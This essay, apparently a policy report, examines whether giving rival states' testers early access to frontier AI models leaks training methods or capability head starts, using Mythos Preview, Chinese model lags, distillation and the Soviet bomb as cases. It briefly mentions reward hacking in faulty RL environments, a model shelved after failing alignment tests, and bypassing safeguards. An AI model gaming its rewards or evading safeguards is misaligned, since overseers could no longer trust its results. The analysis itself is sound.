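A single page of documentation can tell a rival more about training than a long series of tests. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can read it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the main stage of training took about

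6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A tester who had only V3's answers could not have made that calculation with any confidence. The report also describes the architecture and the main stages of training.

Hurel and colleagues call the methodology, data pipelines and alignment techniques "the blueprint", which explains their high rating for this kind of access. A tester may have good reasons to ask for some of it. For example, if a model scores well on a set of problems, the tester needs to know whether those problems were in the training data. Developers often answer such questions in writing or on a call, as OpenAI did for METR. A spy could ask the same questions, and the developer would have trouble telling the spy from an honest evaluator.

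Evaluators may soon see more. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This could make evaluations much better, but it would also put evaluators close to engineers who know how the next model works. A developer would presumably never give a rival state's staff such a position.

### Copying by distillation

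A rival can also copy a model's behaviour without learning how it was built. In 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee, working jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. The committees argued that much of China's apparent progress depends on this copying. They have a political interest in that conclusion, and it's hard to say how much weaker the Chinese models would be without the copying.

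In February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16.5 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

An evaluation usually involves far fewer. Suppose a tester sets a model 200 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, and that an average attempt takes 50 exchanges because the model has to use tools and read the results:

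200 × 10 × 50 = 100,000 exchanges

16.5 million ÷ 100,000 = 165

The three alleged campaigns together would equal 165 evaluations of that size, or about 16,500 simple tests of 1,000 questions with one answer to each.

DeepSeek's alleged share, however, was 150,000 exchanges, only one and a half times as many as in the imagined evaluation. If that many well-chosen exchanges were worth setting up fraudulent accounts for, a large evaluation could be valuable too. A rival's testers could choose tasks partly for their value as training material, and a raw chain of thought would make each exchange more useful.

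The rival's gains would still be limited. Distillation teaches a model to imitate another model's behaviour, and the engineers who use it don't learn how to produce the next advance. Once the developer releases the model, anyone willing to break the terms of service can collect many more outputs than a test would allow.

### How much is already public?

Supporters of access reply that researchers publish many of the methods anyway, which is true of much of the basic knowledge. The standard architecture has been public for years. DeepSeek publishes model weights along with technical reports that explain how it trained the models, including how it taught them to reason. Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AISI, shows how to set up an evaluation but contains nothing about training.

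The leading American developers have said much less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, as quoted by Carlini and colleagues, stated that it contained no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 the same year.

The leading developers still kept most of this private in late 2026. But on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to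 justify publishing them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) welcomed this as "great and rare transparency".

Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which included three models that Anthropic had not released. The most recent, from November, had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. By the next morning in Beijing, 机器之心 had reported all these figures in Chinese.

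So a rival that had never tested the November model could know that it existed and roughly how much better it was. A tester would have learned far more about its specific strengths and weaknesses, but Anthropic evidently thought it acceptable to reveal how capable the model was overall.

The loss figures are of limited use to a competitor. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A Chinese developer couldn't place its own model on either curve. The curves also don't show what the engineers did to reduce the loss.

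### What the developers still keep back

Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this progress as better software that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. If one company needs 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another reaches the same capability with 10²⁵, the second company's methods are ten times as efficient. Anyone who learned those methods could train a comparable model at a tenth of the cost, or a better one for the same money.

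Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates were typically too high. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

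Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same information that day. McCandlish said that laboratories normally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that publishing it would have some downside for Anthropic, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Some of the most valuable methods probably concern reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (0.902 to 0.904) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but scored about 130, 133 and 140. Pretraining can't explain these differences, so most of the improvement must have come later in training.

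According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks and gets a score. One badly designed environment can teach a model to get a high score without doing the task properly. Building so many environments and finding the faulty ones takes a lot of experience. A tester may be able to tell from a finished model's answers that the training worked, but can't use those answers to reconstruct the environments.

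Kaplan was arguing about policy, which may have influenced the choice of evidence. Anthropic wants regulators to lower the training compute threshold for their rules, and the claim that compute is a poor guide to capability supports that. Kaplan was also arguing against OpenAI's proposal to base limits on pretraining loss, and the importance of reinforcement learning supports that argument. However, McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the company wasn't simply arguing for its own convenience. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and the final training run. A rival that had the methods but too few chips would therefore still be at a disadvantage.

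### Would a test expose these secrets?

Public access to the released Claude models has already provided a rough test of this question. Researchers could question the models for months and run any benchmark they liked, but their estimates of training compute were still typically too high. If they judged from a model's performance that training had taken 10²⁷ operations when it had actually taken 10²⁶, they would have been right about what the model could do but missed what would interest a competitor most, a tenfold gain in efficiency.

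A model can perform well because of more compute or better methods, and its performance alone doesn't show which. To judge how efficient the methods are, a tester also needs to know how much compute was used, and that figure has to come from the developer, a leak or a guess. Even then, the tester would know only that the methods were good, not what they were.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter replying to backslashN thought that Mythos and Fable probably did. The public estimates also came from people who mostly don't train frontier models. Engineers at a leading Chinese developer know what their own methods achieve with a given amount of compute, so they would have a better idea of what to look for.

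OpenAI's loss figures offer another test, because they gave outsiders an internal measurement that they could not have obtained by questioning the model. At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Something important had evidently changed at OpenAI, but they could not tell from the data what it was, and they discussed what further information would help. OpenAI's progress on capability tests did not speed up as much, and researchers haven't agreed on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

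A hint of that kind may still be useful to a rival with its own laboratory. If its engineers are choosing between ten lines of research, evidence that a competitor has made a breakthrough in pretraining might persuade them to drop the three that concern something else, though they would have to find the breakthrough themselves. In this case, they could have got the hint from OpenAI's website without testing the model.

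The most direct way for an evaluator to learn a training secret is for the developer to share it. This may have happened with Mythos Preview. The model scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's index than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic described the details of the advance behind the gain as "research-sensitive" but gave outside reviewers more information than it published. Those reviewers would have learned something about how Anthropic built the model that other outsiders could not learn from its answers. A rival's testers would learn it too if Anthropic briefed them in the same way, even if they could only send the model questions and read its replies.

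## How long does a tester's head start last?

A tester who learns nothing about how a developer trained a model still finds out early what the model can do. That head start ends on the earliest of three dates: the day the developer puts the model on general sale, the day the rival finishes a model that is just as good, or the day someone leaks the model or the findings. If *A* is the day of first access, and *R*, *E* and *L* are the days of the release, the rival's equal model and the leak, then

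head start = the earliest of *R*, *E* and *L*, minus *A*.

A tester's head start on an ordinary commercial model nearly always ends when the model is released, before the rival's own developers can match it. Outside testing usually starts a few weeks before launch at most, while Chinese developers have needed several months to match a leading American model. The rival's developers catch up before release mainly when a model is held back.

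### The calendar for Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the Mythos-class model for general use, went on sale on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement.

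Government bodies and other outside groups also tested Mythos Preview, some of them before the announcement. The day they first received it is uncertain, but it was probably no earlier than 24 February, since a developer would hardly give outsiders a model that its own staff had not yet used. The head start therefore depends on an assumption about first access:

| Assumed first access | Days to announcement (7 April) | Days to Fable 5's launch (9 June) | Days to Fable 5's return (30 June) |
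|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, with Anthropic's staff | 42 | 105 | 126 |
| 10 March, for 20 business days of testing | 28 | 91 | 112 |
| 31 March, for one week of testing | 7 | 70 | 91 |
| 7 April, with the first partners | 0 | 63 | 84 |

The last column accounts for the export directive, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. The Commerce Department restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. The withdrawal lasted 18 days. A rival that had tried the model during its first three days on sale had already learned something, while one that had not would have waited 21 days longer than it expected.

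Which column matters depends on what the rival wants to know. If it only wants to know how good Mythos Preview is at hacking, the head start ended on 7 April or soon after. Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages with the announcement. Britain's AISI then reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag challenges and, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A rival's tester could have known this at most six weeks early, and probably less.

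A rival that wants to try Mythos Preview for itself would find Fable 5 an imperfect substitute. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's AI policies, describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, among other areas. A tester who had used Mythos Preview therefore kept some of the head start after 9 June in the areas that worry governments most.

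A test result can also go out of date before the head start ends. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A rival whose testers had seen only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

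### Weeks for most models, months for a few

Mythos Preview is an extreme case. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators normally get a model a few days to a few weeks before launch. If the model then goes straight on general sale, a tester's head start lasts about as long as the test.

Developers have a longer head start than testers. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Engineers need that time to train the models to refuse harmful requests, cut running costs and improve performance on important tasks. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. A tester who received o3 on the day of the announcement would have had it nearly four months before its release, though everybody else would have known the headline scores.

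These waits could grow if governments ask to see models sooner. The America First Policy Institute wants American agencies to have access to a model as soon as it becomes its developer's best, whatever its stage of development. If a foreign tester got similar access, its head start would be closer to the developer's own two months than to the usual few weeks.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

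When a developer doesn't release a model, a rival can still build its own. Researchers usually measure the delay by finding an older American model that performs as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between the two release dates.

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to combine the results of many benchmarks and estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

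AISI got similar results from its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also tested it on simulated networks. The best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI found in December 2026, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, that the gap had "broadly held".

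The answer depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek put its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, three to six months behind, while CAISI put it at about eight months.

| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | What the estimate covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General ability | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
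| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Attacks on three new simulated networks | About 4 |

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, it found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. This compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, although the strongest open models in AISI's and CAISI's tests were Chinese.

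Some observers think the gap has almost vanished. Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Stanford University's AI Index had already put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

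But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. These scores were close because both models were near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

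Developers' own claims also tend to make the gap look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test that no developer could have trained on. CAISI is an American government body and may not welcome evidence that the American lead is gone, but AISI has less at stake and its estimates for GLM-5.2 are similar. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

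None of these comparisons includes the Chinese companies' unreleased models. In the Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that China might well have very good private models. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, doubted in the same article that China had enough advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Whether the lead is four months or nine matters a great deal if the developer never releases the model, but hardly at all if the tester's head start is only a matter of weeks.

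### When did other models match Mythos Preview?

American competitors took a few weeks to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out later in April 2026 and completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. In CAISI's tests, it scored higher than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges (70.5% to 65.6%) and lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). By late June, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for security work, which beat the newer Mythos 5 on some important benchmarks, according to Axios.

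So a rival that could get an OpenAI account, perhaps through a front company, would have had access to something close to Mythos Preview within weeks. This would have been the public version, with OpenAI's filters on. That would have been enough to learn roughly what the new generation of models could do, but not to use all of those capabilities.

Chinese models took longer. In June, security researchers found that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). But finding a bug is only part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

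Kimi K3, which came out exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was better but still fell short. The two government institutes tested it together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 22 for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview and step 28.5 for the best American models by then. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

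Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest one. The comparison did not include the original Mythos Preview, so the match with it is indirect. But if Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the preview, a Chinese developer matched the preview about six months after Anthropic announced it and seven to eight months after Anthropic's staff first used it.

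That is much longer than the 63 days between the announcement and Fable 5's launch. If a rival's testers had used Mythos Preview in March, they would have had hacking ability that no Chinese company could supply until the autumn. However, they could have used it only during the test, and the developer could have read their logs.

When a rival finishes its own equivalent model may also depend on when the American one is released. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they can't do much copying until they can use a model, so each month that an American developer holds one back could also delay the Chinese equivalent. Early testing would then be more useful to the rival, which could collect some of the model's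 outputs before release. The figures for K3.1 Pro don't settle whether Chinese developers rely on distillation, since Moonshot might have reached the same level by its own methods.

### Models that never go on sale

A rival can't always get access to a model by waiting for its release. Mythos Preview, for example, never went on general sale, largely because of its skill at hacking.

OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator had tested the model. If one had, its head start in knowing the model's abilities would probably have lasted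 only a little longer than planned, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The evaluator could have remained the only outsider to know how GPT-6.1 misbehaved, but a rival would have had little use for that knowledge, except perhaps to avoid the same mistakes in its own models.

Versions of a model with safeguards turned off usually stay private too. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 after disabling their system-level safeguards, which are filters that run alongside a model. Customers cannot turn these filters off. The models still had their own trained refusals. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview.

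For these versions, the head start continues after the commercial launch. A better end date is the release of an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can remove its safeguards. AISI measures the gap between open and closed models partly because it shows how long defenders have before the same abilities are available without safeguards. For Mythos 5, the wait was about five months, from June to November. A rival that found a reliable way to bypass the commercial model's safeguards would have had a shorter wait, as would a Chinese agency that could ask Moonshot for K3.1 Pro before the weights were public.

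### Are unreleased models the main American lead?

Some analysts think that American laboratories' unreleased models matter more than their public ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the unreleased models as the United States' "greatest technological advantage". They argue that a country that copies public models will always be a few months behind, so it has to steal an unreleased model to catch up. It can then use that model to help with research for the next one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* adds that Chinese developers could get around American limits on chips by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones.

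Some evidence supports the part about research. Anthropic says, according to the America First Policy Institute, that its staff produced eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code. Anthropic has also disclosed that it uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. A company that has such a model two months before its competitors may be able to start on the next one sooner.

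But two months is a modest part of the total American lead. Suppose that public American models are four to eight months ahead of public Chinese ones, and that American developers have another two months in reserve. The total lead is then six to ten months, and unreleased models account for a fifth to a third of it. If Chinese companies also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, the share is smaller. Internal models might also speed up research enough to widen the lead, but this calculation ignores that effect, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

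The argument is also mainly about theft. Someone who steals the weights can run thousands of copies of the model for as long as they have spare computing power. A tester has an account for a few weeks and a limited number of queries, and the developer may be monitoring how they use it. The tester can find out that the model would make a good research assistant, but can't use it for a rival's research programme for long without someone noticing.

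People who doubt the value of early access argue that users learn most of what matters on launch day. Developers publish benchmark scores and long safety reports with each important model, and thousands of people start testing it within hours. Together they try far more than a small team could in a week or two. This argument is strong for ordinary models such as GPT-5.5 but weaker for Mythos Preview, because its launch gave the public many documents but gave accounts only to selected organisations. Testers could check the claims in those documents and put their own questions to the model, but the public could not.

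### Leaks through people with early access

Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The users belonged to a private Discord group, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was on the network, helped by details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. The group reportedly still had access on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement.

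Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Neither account suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

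In an earlier breach, Anthropic left details of Mythos in a database that anyone could read, and Fortune revealed that the model existed. An attentive rival would have known about it before the official announcement, without help from a tester or a spy.

Government access led to a similar lapse at xAI in July 2025, when a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of the company's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. In both this case and the Mythos case, the weak point was someone outside the developer who had a legitimate connection to the models. Neither was an evaluator, but an evaluator's login could be exposed in the same way.

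David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak of Mythos was inevitable. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, so thousands of people probably had access. Lindner also argued that if a random group on Discord could get in, China must already have done so. That is a guess, because the group had a contractor's inside knowledge and nobody has published evidence of Chinese access.

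If Lindner is right, official access would have given China very little extra time with Mythos Preview. In the formula, *L* would be 7 April or soon after, so testers who had started on 10 March would have been about four weeks ahead of their own country's spies. The testers might still have had a better version, with fewer safeguards, and help from Anthropic's staff. A state that had gained access secretly would have reason to hide it, so we can infer little from the lack of public evidence.

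## Does learning early that something is possible help a rival catch up?

A rival's testers might discover, a few weeks before everyone else, that an American model can do something no earlier model could. Developers in the rival state could then take up a goal they had thought out of reach, or drop research that now looks unpromising, and its officials could start preparing for the new model. The testers would learn much less about how the host achieved the result.

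### Proof, hints and warning

Proof that something is possible matters most to people who doubted it enough not to try. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 300 if it worked. A developer who gives it a 20% chance expects a return of 0.2 × 300 = 60, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't start. If a competitor then succeeds, the developer's estimate moves much closer to 100% and the project becomes an obvious choice. A developer who had put the chance at 60% expected a return of 180, so it would have started already, and the competitor's success would only reassure it.

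A hint about which method works shortens the search. Suppose eight approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to try. A team that tries them one at a time needs 4.5 months on average. If a hint rules out six of the wrong ones, the average falls to 1.5 months. The team still has to build the finished system, which takes as long as before.

Warning time is useful even to people who aren't building anything. A general who learns what a rival's new weapon can do may move troops or change a plan without knowing how the weapon works.

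A state can often prove it has a capability without revealing much about how to achieve it. *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, by the strategist Bernard Brodie, says that a demonstration need not disclose new advances in design. A black-box test of an AI model is a long and unusually thorough demonstration.

### From o1 to R1

The clearest example in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. These results gave doubters evidence that a language model could improve this much at reasoning.

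OpenAI also gave a substantial hint about how it built o1. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that results got better with more of this training and with more time to think. It published several sample chains of thought and described how o1 corrected its mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones and changed approach when stuck. It did not disclose the algorithm, the practice problems or the amount of computing power, and it hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons.

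Outsiders made a lot of progress in working out how OpenAI's o1 worked. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* tried to infer the method from OpenAI's few sentences about training. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 used no separate search algorithm and had learned to explore possibilities within its chain of thought. If that was right, a competitor could skip some much more complicated designs. But the primer acknowledged that outsiders did not know exactly how o1 worked.

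DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, while OpenAI had reported 74.4% for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 had scored 77.3%. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, judged that R1 matched o1, but noted that OpenAI had already announced the much stronger o3.

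DeepSeek published far more about its method than OpenAI had. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's V3 base model. They gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. The program rewarded correct answers and the right format, but did not grade the reasoning. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then calculated how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt:

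advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The developer therefore needs hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

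R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek had not trained it on worked examples of this. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training, partly because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

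### What could private access to o1 have added?

If a Chinese institute had tested o1 a month before the announcement, it would have learned a month early that such a model was possible. If OpenAI had also shown it the raw chains of thought, a Chinese developer could have trained a model on them. But DeepSeek could train a reasoning model without them, since its R1-Zero acquired similar habits of reasoning from rewards alone.

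The test would not have revealed OpenAI's training method and might not have shown how capable o1 was. *OpenAI o1* reports that METR "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had.

Learning about o1 a month earlier could probably have brought R1 forward by a month at most. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, well before OpenAI announced o1. V3, the model they built R1 on, came out only in December, so if the team was waiting for V3, earlier news of o1 would have saved even less time.

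R1 is still an imperfect measure of how much an announcement alone can help a competitor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-4o. It is also unclear how much the announcement influenced DeepSeek, which might have built a reasoning model at about the same time anyway.

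In the nearest parallel from 2026, Moonshot probably matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability about six months after Anthropic announced the model. This case is harder to interpret because it is unclear how much copying, independent research and a response to the announcement each contributed.

### How much time did spies save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a rival learning a technical secret early. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises a book by the historian David Holloway, gives a best estimate that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, spying would have saved between 16 months and a little over three years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cited estimates of about two years.

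In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more cautious. He thinks the saving is very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. They had reason to, because even after the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, they could not be sure it was reliable, according to Holloway's account in The New York Review of Books.

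Fuchs gave the Soviets much more than a tester would normally get. He explained how to compress the plutonium with conventional explosives, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's internal documents on training. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. The estimate of about two years therefore measures the value of detailed secrets. It presumably excludes whatever the Soviets gained from the public news of Hiroshima, which they would have heard anyway.

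The private warnings had less effect than one might expect. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin about it. Stalin restarted nuclear research that year, but progress was slow. In 1945 Fuchs reported that the Americans planned a test for 10 July. A KGB officer said that Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were disinformation meant to make the Soviet Union waste resources.

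After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov to "ask for whatever you like". Proof that the physics worked may have been only part of what changed his mind. Hiroshima also showed how much political power the bomb gave the United States, and the end of the war was freeing people and materials. The episode may therefore be weaker evidence that proof helps a rival catch up than it looks.

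A tester's report would be easier to believe than a spy's, because the tester has used the model and can repeat the experiment. That could be one advantage of official access. But leaders might still suspect that the host had shown their experts an unrepresentative version of the model, and the experts would then have to persuade them otherwise before the head start ran out.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

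Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a general account of how it had built the bomb. The report described which methods of producing the explosive material had worked and roughly how. Smyth, the physicist who wrote it, acknowledged that secrecy had forced the omission of "many interesting developments". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was willing to release the broad picture because he thought newspapers would soon piece it together, but he wanted to protect the details. Some critics thought the broad picture was more useful than the details to a country starting out.

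The New York Review of Books notes that Soviet scientists used the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, along with secret intelligence, to choose among possible approaches. They also read it closely. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen by-product had nearly stopped the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford. American officials removed that sentence from the next edition, but it appeared in the Russian translation. A reactor designer who knew about the problem in advance could prepare for it.

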